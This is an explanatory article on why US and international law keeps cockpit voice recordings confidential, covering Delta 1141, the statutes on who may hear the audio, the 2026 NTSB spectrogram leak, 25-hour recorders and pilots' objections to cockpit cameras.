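# Confidentiality of cockpit voice recordings and the pilot privacy debate

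## What a cockpit voice recorder captures and why its audio became confidential

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) is a crash-protected device that records speech, radio calls and other sounds on the flight deck, overwriting the oldest audio. Airliners have carried one since the 1960s, alongside a flight data recorder (FDR), which stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions. Investigators rely on both after an accident. US law forbids them to release the cockpit audio to the public, but they publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Arguments about these recordings often mix four questions that are better treated separately: whether to record at all, who holds the recording, who may hear it, and what they may use it for.

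The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and enforces them, including against pilots. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for accident investigation in a document called Annex 13, which member states implement through their own laws. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) is the largest airline pilots' union. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents national pilots' associations.

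### Two recorders

Flight data recorders came before cockpit voice recorders. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which in the 1950s both wrote the rules and investigated accidents, ordered them in 1957 for jets that weighed over 12,500 pounds and flew above 25,000 feet. *Flight Recordings as Evidence in Civil Litigation* (Delory, 1975) describes how five styli marked the time, altitude, airspeed, vertical acceleration and heading on a moving strip. In 1970 the FAA told airlines to record more measurements, including pitch and flap position. Investigators could closely reconstruct an aircraft's path from these data and still have little idea why the crew had flown it that way.

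The voice recorder was meant to fill that gap. The early model had four channels, one for all conversation in the cockpit and three for what each of three crew members said over the radio or intercom. The cockpit microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the two pilots, according to the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), and it also picks up engine noise, stall warnings, the landing gear extending, and assorted clicks and pops.

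Investigators can learn a lot from the noises on a recording. Informa Markets, a trade publisher, recounts that after an Atlas Air freighter crashed near Houston in 2019, investigators matched a click on the recording to the switch used to abandon a landing and climb. A Learjet that overran a runway in South Carolina in 2008 had no data recorder, so investigators worked out its engine speed from the frequencies in the sound, and its acceleration and ground speed from the timing of the tyres rolling over grooves in the runway.

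The two recorders also cover different parts of a flight. Under the rules Delory describes, the data recorder had to run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. A voice recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until it powers down, so it also records the waiting and taxiing, when a crew has time to chat.

How much audio survives depends on the length of the recording loop. The first recorders kept 30 minutes. The FAA dates their introduction to 1966, two years after it adopted the requirement. The minimum later rose to 2 hours, and for newly built aircraft it is now 25 hours. A serious crash cuts the electrical power, which preserves whatever is on the loop. After a lesser incident, someone, normally the crew, has to switch the recorder off by hand, or it will record over the relevant audio. Overwriting has also been a crude form of privacy protection, because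 a 30-minute loop erased most of what a crew said on an uneventful flight before the aircraft reached the gate.

### The terms of the 1960s

Pilots in Australia, where the scientist David Warren developed a prototype cockpit voice recorder in the 1950s, opposed the device from the start as a way of spying on them.

At the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004), held to discuss cockpit cameras, Christopher Julius, a lawyer for the Board, testified that the FAA had justified its 1964 rule by the "firsthand information" a recording would give of how a crew understood an emergency and dealt with it. During the rulemaking, some people urged the FAA to forbid any use of the recordings other than accident investigation. The FAA refused, saying that it could not bind the courts or set rules on who could play back the tapes. It did announce that it would not use the recordings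 in its own enforcement proceedings.

That concession mattered because the FAA was the agency that could act against a pilot's licence, but it covered only one agency and one use. It did not restrict civil courts, prosecutors, employers or the press. By 1975 Delory was advising litigants that cockpit recordings might establish who was at fault in a crash, and discussing how to get them into evidence.

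In 2004 the Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' pilots, gave its members talking points against cockpit cameras, which are reprinted in *Cockpit Image Recorders* (Rapoport and Richter, 2005). The union argued that voice recorders had arrived with "clear guarantees about pilot privacy" that had since disappeared. Rapoport and Richter, who favour cameras, answer that improper disclosures have been rare. Both sides remembered a broader promise than the FAA made in its 1964 reply, which does not amount to a general guarantee of privacy. Airlines or officials may have promised more in labour agreements or in conversation, but the rulemaking, as Julius described it, did not.

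Four years earlier, Jim Hall, then chairman of the NTSB, had told the opposite story. In an April 2000 letter asking the FAA to require cockpit cameras, he credited "the bold support of the airline pilots" with helping to bring in voice recorders. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet that reviewed the correspondence in 2025, judged that Hall exaggerated, and that seems right. He wanted pilots to accept another recorder, and a history of willing pilots helped his case, just as a history of broken promises helped the union's. The events he described also predated the NTSB, which Congress created in 1966. Julius described a more ordinary regulatory process, in which some people asked for a strict limit on use, the FAA granted a small part of it, and the recorders were installed because a rule required them.

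### Delta flight 1141

On August 31, 1988, Captain Larry Davis, co-pilot Carey Kirkland and flight engineer Steven Judd were waiting to take off from Dallas-Fort Worth in a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727. Government documents summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) indicated that the pilots chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before take-off, in breach of federal regulations.

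The crew talked about the coming presidential election, earlier airline crashes, and the recorder. In dialogue that the Deseret News printed the following summer, one crew member said they had forgotten to discuss the flight attendants' dating habits so that it would be on the recorder if they crashed: "Then the media would have a juicy tidbit." The senior flight attendant, Dixie Dunn, asked whether that was what the media looked for. A crew member brought up a Continental crash in Denver and said that crew had been talking about the same subject. One of the crew then said they should leave something on the recorder for "our wives and children", which drew a chuckle.

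Minutes later they began the take-off without having set the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the rear and front edges of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. Davis heard an unusual "snap", and the stall warning began to sound. He applied full power about 22 seconds after the snap. He told investigators that he had thought he could fly the aircraft out of trouble, and that he should have applied full power much sooner. Fourteen people died, including Dunn. The three men survived. Delta fired them in July 1989 and announced that month that they had failed to set the flaps and slats for take-off.

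The NTSB had by then published a transcript, omitting 10 of the 30 minutes as not pertinent to the crash. A Texas state court then ordered Delta, which had the recording, to release it to a local television station, and local and national television broadcast it. Viewers heard the joking, and then screams just before the crash.

The Board's five members voted unanimously to express regret at the order. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that members condemned the broadcast as "lurid entertainment" and a threat to the Board's work. The vote also signalled support for the FAA and the pilots' union, ALPA, which were both calling for a law against such releases.

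The broadcast added little to anyone's understanding of why the aircraft crashed. The public had known about the 13-minute conversation since the previous November, and the tape added the jokes, the voices and the screams. The conversation matters for safety because a crew absorbed in talk may skip a step, and what they joked about has little bearing on that.

### A ban older than the crash

Congress banned the release of cockpit recordings almost six years before the Delta 1141 crash, but news accounts usually present the ban as a consequence of this episode. Revision notes to section 1114 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, where the ban now stands, show that Congress added the provision on October 14, 1982, and restated it in 1990. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, a 2026 NPR story, instead traces the law to Delta 1141 and describes it as Congress's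 response to the embarrassment.

Congress set out the original restriction in one section of *Public Law 97-309* (1982), an act whose stated purpose was to extend an aviation insurance programme for five years. That section told the NTSB to withhold cockpit recordings and transcripts from the public, except for the parts of a transcript that the Board considered "relevant and pertinent" to the accident. The Board had to publish those parts at its public hearing, and no later than 60 days after the accident. At the 2004 hearing, Julius explained that the Board had long released only transcripts of the pertinent portions, and that Congress made this policy law because the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a broad right to government records, put it at risk. The ten minutes missing from the Delta transcript suggest that the restriction was already being applied.

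The law failed in 1989 because its ban on disclosure applied only to the NTSB. Delta also had the recording, and no statute stopped a court from ordering Delta to hand it over.

In the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990* (1990), the U.S. Congress repeated the ban on release by the Board, dropped the 60-day deadline, and added restrictions on discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. A judge could let a party have the audio only after listening to it in private and finding that the party could not get a fair trial without it. The judge then had to issue a protective order, which limits who may see or hear the evidence and confines its use to the case. If the recording became evidence at trial, it had to stay under seal.

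The law was a compromise, as the president who signed it acknowledged. Bush (1990) wrote that the recordings needed protection from "sensationalism", but also that courts should give "prompt and complete disclosure" to people with an interest in litigation over a crash. Congress therefore allowed the recordings to be used for the fair trial of civil claims as well as for air safety, but put conditions on their use in court. Hall (2000) described the law too strongly in *Statement by NTSB Chairman Jim Hall* when he said that Congress had acted to keep recordings from serving any purpose except air safety. He was responding to a television network's broadcast of the voices of an American Airlines crew who had died in Colombia in 1995.

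In 2000 Congress extended the protection to cockpit video, which airliners did not carry. Julius said the NTSB had asked for this because a lack of legal protection would limit acceptance of the technology. With audio, the recorders had come first, in the 1960s, and statutory protection followed 18 years after the rule.

### The reasons for secrecy

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave three reasons in 2026 for keeping the audio from the public: privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for the victims and their families. Pilots and investigators often add a fourth, candour in the cockpit. These reasons do not all protect the same people or justify the same amount of secrecy.

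Pilots have their own interest in privacy at work. The recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so it captures gossip as well as checklists. Delta 1141 is a strong example because the humiliating material had so little to do with the cause of the crash. But privacy is a better reason for cutting irrelevant talk from a transcript, as the NTSB did, than for withholding what a crew said about a failing engine. The law makes roughly that distinction by requiring the Board to publish the relevant words.

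Respect for the dead and their families better explains why the law treats sound differently from text. A transcript can record that someone cried out without exposing the family to the sound or giving broadcasters audio to play.

The candour argument for confidentiality concerns future crews. A recording is most useful when pilots say aloud what they see and intend, and pilots who expect strangers to hear them may say less. This is plausible but hard to test. The Delta crew's behaviour counts slightly against it, because they knew about the recorder, expected the press to obtain the contents, and joked anyway. But one relaxed crew on a taxiway is weak evidence of how pilots speak when something is going wrong. After a lesser incident, investigators also depend on the crew to stop the recorder before it erases the event, and a crew that expects the recording to become public has less reason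 to do so.

Congress, or at least the Senate committee that reported on the 1990 bill, was mainly concerned with the integrity of investigations. A federal court in *McCoy v. Southwest Airlines Co* (2002) cited the committee's report for the view that one major purpose of the discovery limits was to shield the NTSB from premature public speculation about the cause of a crash. A few seconds of audio can convince the public of an explanation months before investigators have checked it against the flight data and the wreckage. That danger is greatest while an investigation is open, but the statutory ban on releasing the audio has no expiry date. Once the Board has published its findings, the case for continued secrecy has to rest mainly on the interests of the people recorded and their families, and on any effect publication would have on future crews.

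## Who may hear or read a recording, and for what purpose

After an airline accident in the United States, investigators send the cockpit voice recorder to the NTSB's audio laboratory in Washington. The FAA, the airline, lawyers, journalists and prosecutors may all want to know what is on it, and different rules govern each of them. Access is most restricted while the NTSB has the recorder and much less restricted once the airline gets it back.

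### Investigators

The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* sets out the rules for staff as of November 2001. Nobody may play the recording at the crash site. Staff must also secure anything else in the wreckage that may hold sound, such as a passenger's camcorder, and protect its audio in the same way. Only four people may listen without asking permission: the recorder specialist on the case, the investigator in charge, and the directors of two NTSB offices, Aviation Safety and Research and Engineering. Everyone who listens must sign a log each time. If the directors hear something that would help the team in the field, they pass it on over a secure landline, but they must not play the recording over the phone.

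When the audio looks useful, the directors and the investigator in charge can convene a group to transcribe it. They must invite the FAA and typically invite the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the airline, with one representative each. At least one member has to be a pilot qualified on the aircraft type, and others are there because they know the crew's voices or the company's procedures. The crew cannot join. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement, leave their electronic devices outside, and stay with the group until they have finished the transcript. The chair then collects and destroys their notes.

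The group's job is to write down words and sounds without interpreting them. It may record a "sound similar to" a flap handle moving, for instance, but it should not attribute a click to a particular action unless the sound is distinctive enough to identify by itself. Members transcribe all the talk in their assigned portion, including gossip. The two directors then decide what to cut as irrelevant or as swearing, so the airline's and union's representatives hear everything but do not choose what the public will read. Surviving crew members may also listen, as a courtesy. Their comments go into the accompanying report and do not change the transcript.

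This procedure was designed for short recordings. The NTSB handbook allows one to two days or more to transcribe 30 minutes of audio, and says that in a major investigation the group generally transcribes the whole recording. At that pace, a full 25-hour recording would take at least 50 working days. Investigators will presumably transcribe only parts of it, so the directors' choice of parts matters more than it used to.

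The airline can fix a hazard before the final report comes out. A group member may take a safety lesson back to the company after notifying the NTSB, but may not repeat anything the crew said. This rule lets the airline learn from a recording without circulating it, and is probably the most useful idea in the handbook. But pilots cannot enforce the rule, because the handbook expressly creates no rights for anyone.

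The secrecy was still in place in January 2026, when the NTSB showed reporters one of its soundproofed listening rooms, according to Michigan Public. A more basic problem is losing the audio. Godlewski (2026) reported in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* that the loss of the recording from Alaska Airlines flight 1282 had prompted an FAA safety alert on preserving audio after accidents.

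### The public

The NTSB must normally give its records to anyone who asks for them, but section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars it from disclosing "any part" of a cockpit recording. The same section requires the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of the transcript. It must do so at its public hearing if it holds one, or otherwise when most of the other factual reports enter the public docket, the online file of evidence for the investigation. The NTSB may also refer to a recording in a safety recommendation at any time, so it can issue an urgent warning before it publishes the transcript.

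In May 2026 the NTSB followed this timetable, but the audio still became public. The previous November, UPS cargo flight 2976 had lost an engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing the three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The Board held a two-day hearing and released the docket. In closing remarks on May 20, the NTSB (2026) noted that everything entered into the record would become part of that docket. According to Skores's CNN article *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, the docket held thousands of pages of reports, a transcript of the cockpit recording, and a PDF file containing a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each sound frequency is over time.

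Investigators had made the image because they could not explain a high-pitched ringing that began just after the aircraft's nose lifted for take-off. Scott Manley, an engineer and pilot who makes YouTube videos, suggested on social media that the NTSB had in effect released the audio. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, told Michigan Public that he turned the image back into sound in about ten minutes, using code that an AI tool wrote for him. McElhone did not post the result online, but other people posted theirs. The clip that circulated contained the last 30 seconds of the flight and sounds from NTSB tests on another aircraft.

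### Why the picture could be played

To make a spectrogram, software cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and measures how much of each frequency every slice contains. In symbols, for slice $m$ and frequency step $k$,

$$X(m,k)=\sum_n x(n)\,w(n-mH)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Here $x(n)$ is the recorded sound, sample by sample. The window $w$ picks out one slice, $H$ is the distance from one slice to the next, and $N$ sets how finely the software divides up the frequencies. Each $X(m,k)$ is a complex number whose size is the strength of that frequency and whose angle, called the phase, is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. A spectrogram shows the sizes as colours or shades of grey and leaves out the phases.

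Without the phases, nobody can simply run the calculation backwards. But the slices overlap, so each moment of sound contributes to several columns of the image, and most combinations of phases would make those columns inconsistent. In 1984, Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published a method that uses this constraint. The software starts with guessed phases, builds a sound from them, and computes that sound's spectrogram. It keeps the new phases, restores the strengths from the original image, and repeats until the computed spectrogram roughly matches the original. Someone working from a published picture must first convert its colours into numbers, which is easy if the axes and colour scale are printed beside it. A coarse image gives a rough, metallic copy, but a listener can often still make out speech.

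An NTSB spokesperson told Skores that "Nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture," but audio engineers must have known. Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots killed* pointed out that the technology had existed for a while and that AI had made it easier to use, and McElhone described his own work in much the same way. More likely, nobody who cleared the docket thought of the spectrogram as a copy of the recording. Before AI tools could write the code, the few people who knew how to turn a spectrogram back into sound also had little reason to look in an accident docket.

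The NTSB announced in its *Docket Status* notice that the whole docket system was temporarily unavailable while staff examined the problem. The Board had taken down the documents for thousands of investigations because of images of this kind. By the end of May it had restored most of them, including the UPS docket, but Michigan Public reported that 41 were still under review. The Board said it was evaluating additional safeguards but had not announced a new standard for sound images, and Congress had not changed the law.

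Section 1114 fits this case badly. Congress explicitly provided for transcripts and, since 2018, for still images from cockpit video, but not for images of sound. If a spectrogram contains enough information to rebuild the voices, it should probably count as "part" of the recording, which the Board may not disclose. The section also restricts only the Board, not members of the public who reconstruct the audio or websites that carry it, so the NTSB could only urge X and Reddit to remove the posts. Much the same gap let a television station obtain the Delta 1141 tape from the airline in 1989.

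The NTSB could publish less detailed images, or cut out the frequencies that carry speech. Cutting those frequencies would preserve a ringing well above the range of the voices but remove a ringing in the middle of that range. A written description would be safer, but it would give outside engineers less to check, and investigators had still not identified the ringing after the hearing.

Manley thinks the NTSB should not have published the image, and he regrets not warning the Board privately. He also said the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the reconstruction than they had seemed to him in the transcript. A transcript is supposed to be the more dignified form of disclosure, but this one may have been slightly unfair to the crew. One listener's impression is little reason to release the audio of a fatal crash, but it suggests that publishing only the words can mislead too.

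### People suing over a crash

Someone suing an airline may need more than the published transcript. In 1990 Congress limited the discovery of cockpit audio and the unpublished parts of transcripts, and those limits are now in section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. Before releasing the recording, a judge must find that the available parts of the transcript are not enough for a fair trial.

A court can order disclosure of unpublished parts of the transcript only if the recording itself is unavailable. This is odd, because reading the extra text is less intrusive than hearing the voices. Congress may have wanted courts to rely on the original recording rather than the NTSB's working papers. Few of those papers may survive anyway, because under the NTSB handbook, staff must destroy drafts and notes once they have settled the final transcript, unless a freedom-of-information request is pending.

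If the judge releases the recording, a protective order and, at trial, a seal prevent its disclosure outside the case. Litigants cannot use the NTSB's report as evidence in a damages claim, so they must prove the cause of the crash themselves, which makes the recording more valuable to them.

Canadian judges have more discretion. Under Canada's accident investigation statute, a cockpit recording is privileged, meaning protected from disclosure in court. A judge examines it in private, hears from the Transportation Safety Board, and orders its release if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The Supreme Court of Canada applied this test in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* in 2022. Passengers had sued after an Air Canada flight hit the ground short of the runway at Halifax in 2015, and Airbus, one of the defendants, wanted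 the recording. The Court upheld an order to disclose it to the parties on confidential terms. It also held that the Board had no right to argue its case to the judge without the other parties present.

In the United States, Congress has already weighed secrecy against fairness, so the judge decides only whether a fair trial requires the recording. A Canadian judge weighs the two in each case and can consider how far disclosure might harm pilots' privacy and air safety. This gives investigators stronger grounds to object, but in *Carroll-Byrne* they objected and lost. Canadian pilots have one protection that section 1154 lacks. Even after a court has released a recording, nobody may use it against the crew in disciplinary or legal proceedings. Section 1154 limits a recording to the case in which it was released, but if the pilots are defendants in that case, it can be used against them.

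### The regulator and the employer

The FAA has a representative in the NTSB's transcription group and can get recordings through the NTSB for investigative purposes. If the NTSB does not take part in an investigation, the FAA may take possession of the recorder. Because the FAA can obtain recordings, the protection for pilots has to come from a limit on how it uses them. The FAA cites 14 CFR 121.359(h), the regulation for airlines, as prohibiting it from using information from a recording to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's certificate. This regulation makes the 1964 promise binding. The FAA can still bring a case over the same flight if it can prove it from other evidence, such as radar or the flight data recorder.

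Regulations in 14 CFR part 193 also protect safety information that people give the FAA voluntarily. The FAA says that they cover voluntarily supplied recordings of any length, and that there have been no reports of the agency misusing a recording or passing one to unauthorised people. That is a good record, but it rests on the agency's own account and has little bearing on how employers use recordings.

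While the investigation is open, the airline usually has one representative in the listening room, who may not tell the company what the crew said. Afterwards the NTSB ordinarily returns the recorder to the owner or operator. On older recorders, staff could remove the tape and return the empty unit early. They cannot easily separate solid-state memory from the unit, so under the NTSB handbook they keep the whole recorder until the investigation is complete, unless the directors authorise an earlier release. The airline then gets the original audio, including conversations the directors cut from the transcript as unrelated to the accident.

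No FAA rule limits how an airline uses a recording. In its 2026 rule on 25-hour recorders, the FAA described such use as "beyond FAA's regulatory reach" and told worried pilots to raise the matter with the operators. A labour agreement or company policy may stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over what it hears, but that protection depends on what the union has been able to negotiate. The FAA, which licenses pilots, may not punish them on the basis of a recording, but no similar federal limit applies to their employer, who can dismiss them.

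Section 366 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which mandated the longer recorders, also directs the FAA to issue rules limiting the use of recordings to government investigations, including criminal ones. An airline's disciplinary hearing is not a government investigation, so such rules would close most of the gap. The FAA's February 2026 rule lengthens the recording but does not include these limits, and its reply to the pilots' privacy comments does not mention the instruction from Congress. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the claim that operators' conduct is outside the FAA's authority.

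A rule limiting the use of recordings to government investigations would, read literally, also exclude people suing over a crash, even though section 1154 gives them access under certain conditions. A regulation cannot override a statute, so the FAA would have to make an exception for them. It would also have to decide whether an airline could still study its own recordings for safety lessons, a use that threatens pilots much less than discipline does.

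### Prosecutors and other countries

US law does not reserve cockpit voice recordings for safety purposes. Section 366 treats a criminal investigation as a proper use of a recording, and the older US provisions do not forbid that use either. The FAA's restriction covers civil penalties and certificates, and section 1154 covers discovery by parties to a court case.

The international standard, paragraph 5.12 of ICAO's Annex 13, is more protective on paper. It bars the state investigating an accident from releasing cockpit recordings, transcripts, witness statements and certain other records for any purpose except accident investigation, unless a designated authority finds that disclosure or use outweighs the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. For criminal, civil, administrative and disciplinary proceedings, Appendix 2 requires the authority to be satisfied, before it does this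 balancing, that the proceedings cannot establish a material fact without the record. The authority then considers factors such as the purpose for which the record was made, the safeguards against further disclosure, and whether the record points to gross negligence or criminal intent.

Cockpit audio gets more protection than the other records. States must take measures to keep the audio from the public, so a journalist cannot obtain it by winning the balancing test. Transcripts do not have this absolute protection, and investigators may include the pertinent parts in their final report. Under US law, too, the audio is withheld and the relevant words are published.

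Annex 13's weakness is that each country puts it into effect through its own law. A government chooses the authority that applies the test, which may be a court, and can notify ICAO that its practice differs from the standard. Where prosecutors can seize a recorder under ordinary criminal law, investigators may have little say in what happens to it. Even where the test applies, it permits punitive use (to discipline or prosecute the people recorded) in a strong enough case, so Annex 13 does not guarantee that recordings will be used only for safety.

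U.S. confidentiality rules also have limited force abroad. When the NTSB helps with a foreign investigation, section 1114(f) of the U.S. Code requires it to withhold its records until the other country publishes a final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first, unless that country agrees to earlier release. But under the NTSB handbook, staff return the original recording to the foreign investigators and keep no copy, so its confidentiality then depends on that country's law and practice.

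| Party | Access | Permitted use | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB and its transcription group | Full audio, for approved listeners | Finding the cause and preventing further accidents | Listening log, non-disclosure agreement, controlled room |
| Public | Relevant parts of the transcript | No restriction once published | Ban on the NTSB releasing audio |
| People suing over a crash | Audio, if a fair trial requires it | That court case only | Private review by the judge, protective order, sealing |
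| FAA | Through the NTSB, or directly if it investigates alone | Investigation, but not civil penalties or certificate action | 14 CFR 121.359(h); part 193 for voluntary submissions |
| Airline | Full audio once the NTSB returns the recorder | No FAA limit at present | Labour agreement or company policy, if any |
| US prosecutors | No general bar on access | Criminal investigation, which section 366 expressly includes | Ordinary criminal procedure |
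| Authorities abroad | Depends on national law | Accident investigation; other uses if they pass the balancing test | Annex 13, as far as national law applies it |

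## Pilots' objections to longer recordings and cockpit cameras

Jim Johnson, who managed ALPA's legal department, told the NTSB's 2004 hearing on cockpit cameras that Congress had still not ensured that voice recorders were used only for accident investigation, which he considered their original purpose. He said video would make the problem worse. Unions have made the same argument in long disputes over 25-hour voice recorders and cockpit cameras. They fear that recordings will leak, that employers and prosecutors will use them, and that crews who expect this will say less.

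### Leaks

In 2000, *Dateline NBC* broadcast the cockpit recording from American Airlines flight 965, which crashed in Colombia. The Air Current points out that US restrictions did not stop broadcasters from obtaining recordings of accidents abroad. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), written by a committee of operators, manufacturers and unions, cites this case and two others. The second is Gol flight 1907, a Brazilian airliner that collided with a business jet over the Amazon in 2006, and the third is Germanwings flight 9525, which its co-pilot flew into the French Alps in 2015. The committee wrote that audio from all three flights reached the media and the public despite Annex 13.

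At a press conference two days after the Germanwings crash, a French prosecutor described what was on the cockpit voice recording, so better security for the audio would not have kept it private.

Three leaks in two decades fit Rapoport and Richter's view that improper disclosures are rare. But the leaks involved some of the most notorious accidents of their time, the kind whose audio broadcasters most want. US law can do little about such leaks because, as the committee's chairs noted, American aircraft routinely fly where US protections don't apply. The spectrogram affair of 2026 showed that even an agency that guards its recordings closely can release one by mistake.

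Leaked video would be worse than leaked audio. The committee also worried that investigators might suffer post-traumatic stress from repeatedly watching a crew's last minutes.

### Punishment

The Independent Pilots Association, the union of UPS's pilots, told the FAA that other countries were using cockpit recordings to treat accidents as crimes, contrary to Annex 13. Pilots do face prosecution abroad. After the Gol collision, for example, a Brazilian court convicted the two American pilots of the business jet, which had landed safely. But their conviction does not show that the recordings were decisive. Annex 13 also lets a country use recordings in a prosecution if the case passes the balancing test, and the unions want a stricter rule.

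Pilots' more everyday worry is that employers will use recordings to discipline them. IFALPA complains that airlines listen to recordings for purposes other than accident investigation. The FAA's committee warned that employers with access to cockpit video might punish crews who had not been in an accident. Johnson testified in 2004 that only some labour agreements protected pilots from such discipline, and that is still broadly true.

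The unions are right that the law has a gap, but it is much less clear how often airlines exploit it. The FAA's summary of the pilots' complaints includes no count of people disciplined over a recording, and an airline that disciplined someone this way would have little reason to publicise it.

### Self-censorship

Airlines train pilots to share information, question each other's decisions and speak up about mistakes, a practice called crew resource management. Four individuals and the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union, told the FAA that longer recordings would weaken this practice. They argued that crews would censor themselves because employers might misunderstand a remark, and that this could lead to mishaps.

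If this is true, it is the most serious objection, because the recorder would be making flights less safe. The evidence for it is thin. The FAA included the claim in its summary without any supporting data and did not answer it directly. The closest thing to research is CAP 762, a 2006 study by the UK Civil Aviation Authority on image recorders in accident investigation. The FAA's committee cites it as support for the claim that people perform complex tasks less well when someone monitors them. But that concern arose over filming pilots' faces, and a camera pointed at a pilot is a much more obvious form of monitoring than a longer loop on an existing recorder.

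A 25-hour recorder picks up the same sounds as a 2-hour recorder but keeps them longer. Pilots might speak more carefully on aircraft with the longer loop, but they have flown with recorders since the 1960s and many may have stopped thinking about them. The European Union requires 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built since January 2021, so some pilots there presumably fly both older and newer aircraft, and airlines could compare how crews communicate on each. The comparison would be imperfect, since an observer in the cockpit also affects how people talk.

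### Twenty-five hours of sound

In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the parallel runway they were cleared to land on. Their Airbus descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft waiting on the taxiway before it started to climb. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach.

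The NTSB still identified several serious safety issues, but it lacked direct evidence of how the two pilots had made their decisions, how tired they were and what they thought they were looking at. In October 2018 it recommended 25-hour recorders for newly built aircraft and listed 14 events since 2003 in which a recorder had been overwritten. In January 2024 it told the Department of Transportation that overwriting had hampered at least 14 more investigations since the recommendation. That is a rise from about one case a year to more than two, although the Board may also have been counting more carefully. Neither figure measures how many causes went unexplained because the audio was missing.

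After a fatal crash, two hours of sound will usually cover what matters. The other 23 hours of a 25-hour recording are mostly useful to investigators after a near miss, when the aircraft flies on and nobody reports the event until later. Pilots have the most reason to worry about these recordings, because they are still alive and employed and so can be disciplined.

The FAA received 114 submissions on its proposal, and 37 commenters raised privacy. Three individuals sided with the FAA because they thought the value to investigators outweighed the intrusion. Five unions, including ALPA, and 13 individuals feared misuse of the recordings, especially unauthorised release. Fourteen individuals and the Independent Pilots Association raised the possibility of disciplinary, punitive or criminal action.

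Three people raised the narrower point that a 25-hour recording also holds earlier flights unrelated to the event. An airliner on short routes can make several flights in that time with different crews, so an inquiry into one crew's mistake would bring in the conversations of people who had no part in it. This point deserved a better answer than it got. Investigators could copy only the flight they need, but the FAA's rule does not require them to.

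The FAA went ahead with the 25-hour requirement in February 2026. Congress had already required the longer recorders on airliners built after May 16, 2025, and on the existing fleet by May 2030. The FAA also covered newly built private and charter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, which went further than its advisory committee had wanted. It estimated that a 25-hour unit costs at most about $5,209 more than a 2-hour one, and that the added cost would total $69.7 million over 20 years, after discounting future costs, so a few better investigations could justify the rule.

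The FAA concluded that the safety benefit outweighed privacy concerns about recordings "under the control of FAA". Most pilots had little to fear from those recordings and were more worried about airlines, foreign prosecutors and the press.

### Cameras

The NTSB asked for cockpit cameras while it and Egyptian officials were disputing the cause of a crash that the voice recording had not settled. On October 31, 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic off Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit. The voice recorder captured a relief first officer repeatedly saying "I rely on God" in Arabic as the aircraft went down, and then the captain asking what was happening. The fuel switches for both engines moved to cutoff. The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash. Egyptian officials rejected this, pointing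 out that the Board had found no motive and arguing that nobody about to do evil would use that phrase.

In April 2000, while this dispute was under way in private, NTSB chairman Hall wrote to the FAA asking it to require crash-protected image recorders by January 2005 on all commercial aircraft that already had to carry cockpit voice and flight data recorders. He cited five investigations that video would have helped, including EgyptAir. Video could have shown who moved which control, though not the motive.

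The FAA has never agreed to require cockpit cameras, and its reasons have changed. According to The Air Current's account of the correspondence, the agency first referred the question to a committee of RTCA, a standards body, over the NTSB's objection. The committee reported in December 2001 that image recording was feasible, but wanted privacy, security and confidentiality settled before anyone required it. In February 2005 the FAA wrote that the committee had offered nothing compelling enough to justify cameras, and it gave the same reason for the next 15 years without mentioning the unions' concerns. It first cited privacy and security in June 2020. For small aircraft, the FAA objected to the cost of recorders, which it estimated at up to $180 million.

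Privacy is the better reason not to require cameras, but the FAA could address it. The law already bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit video, and the FAA could propose limits on everyone else's use of it as part of a camera rule. If the FAA waits for someone else to solve the privacy problem first, it will wait indefinitely. A House bill of June 2023 would have required airlines to carry 25-hour video recorders alongside the voice recorders, but the video requirement had been dropped by July. The Air Current credits the unions with blocking it.

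ALPA also argues that cameras would mislead investigators. At the 2004 hearing it said that flight data recorders provide more objective evidence and that video could cut a thorough investigation short. In July 2025 it again described images as "subject to misinterpretation". CAP 762 gives this some support, finding that people easily misread images in isolation and may not notice because pictures are so persuasive. For example, a hand resting near a switch can look as if it is moving the switch.

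The British researchers still found that image recorders could add useful information, though they left open whether the gain justified the expense and the loss of privacy. They recommended that trained analysts interpret the images and check them against other evidence, as careful investigators do with sound recordings.

In August 2025 the FAA's committee opposed requiring cameras for airlines and charter operators. It accepted that cockpit video had proved valuable in some investigations, but objected mainly that the law did too little to prevent misuse of the footage. It also said that each type of flight deck would need its own design, possibly with five or six cameras, and that no manufacturer was making a video recorder certified to the relevant US standard. The committee preferred recording more flight data, what the pilots' screens display, and which switches and buttons the pilots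 use. If the FAA did require cameras, the committee wanted none facing the pilots and no views that identified them.

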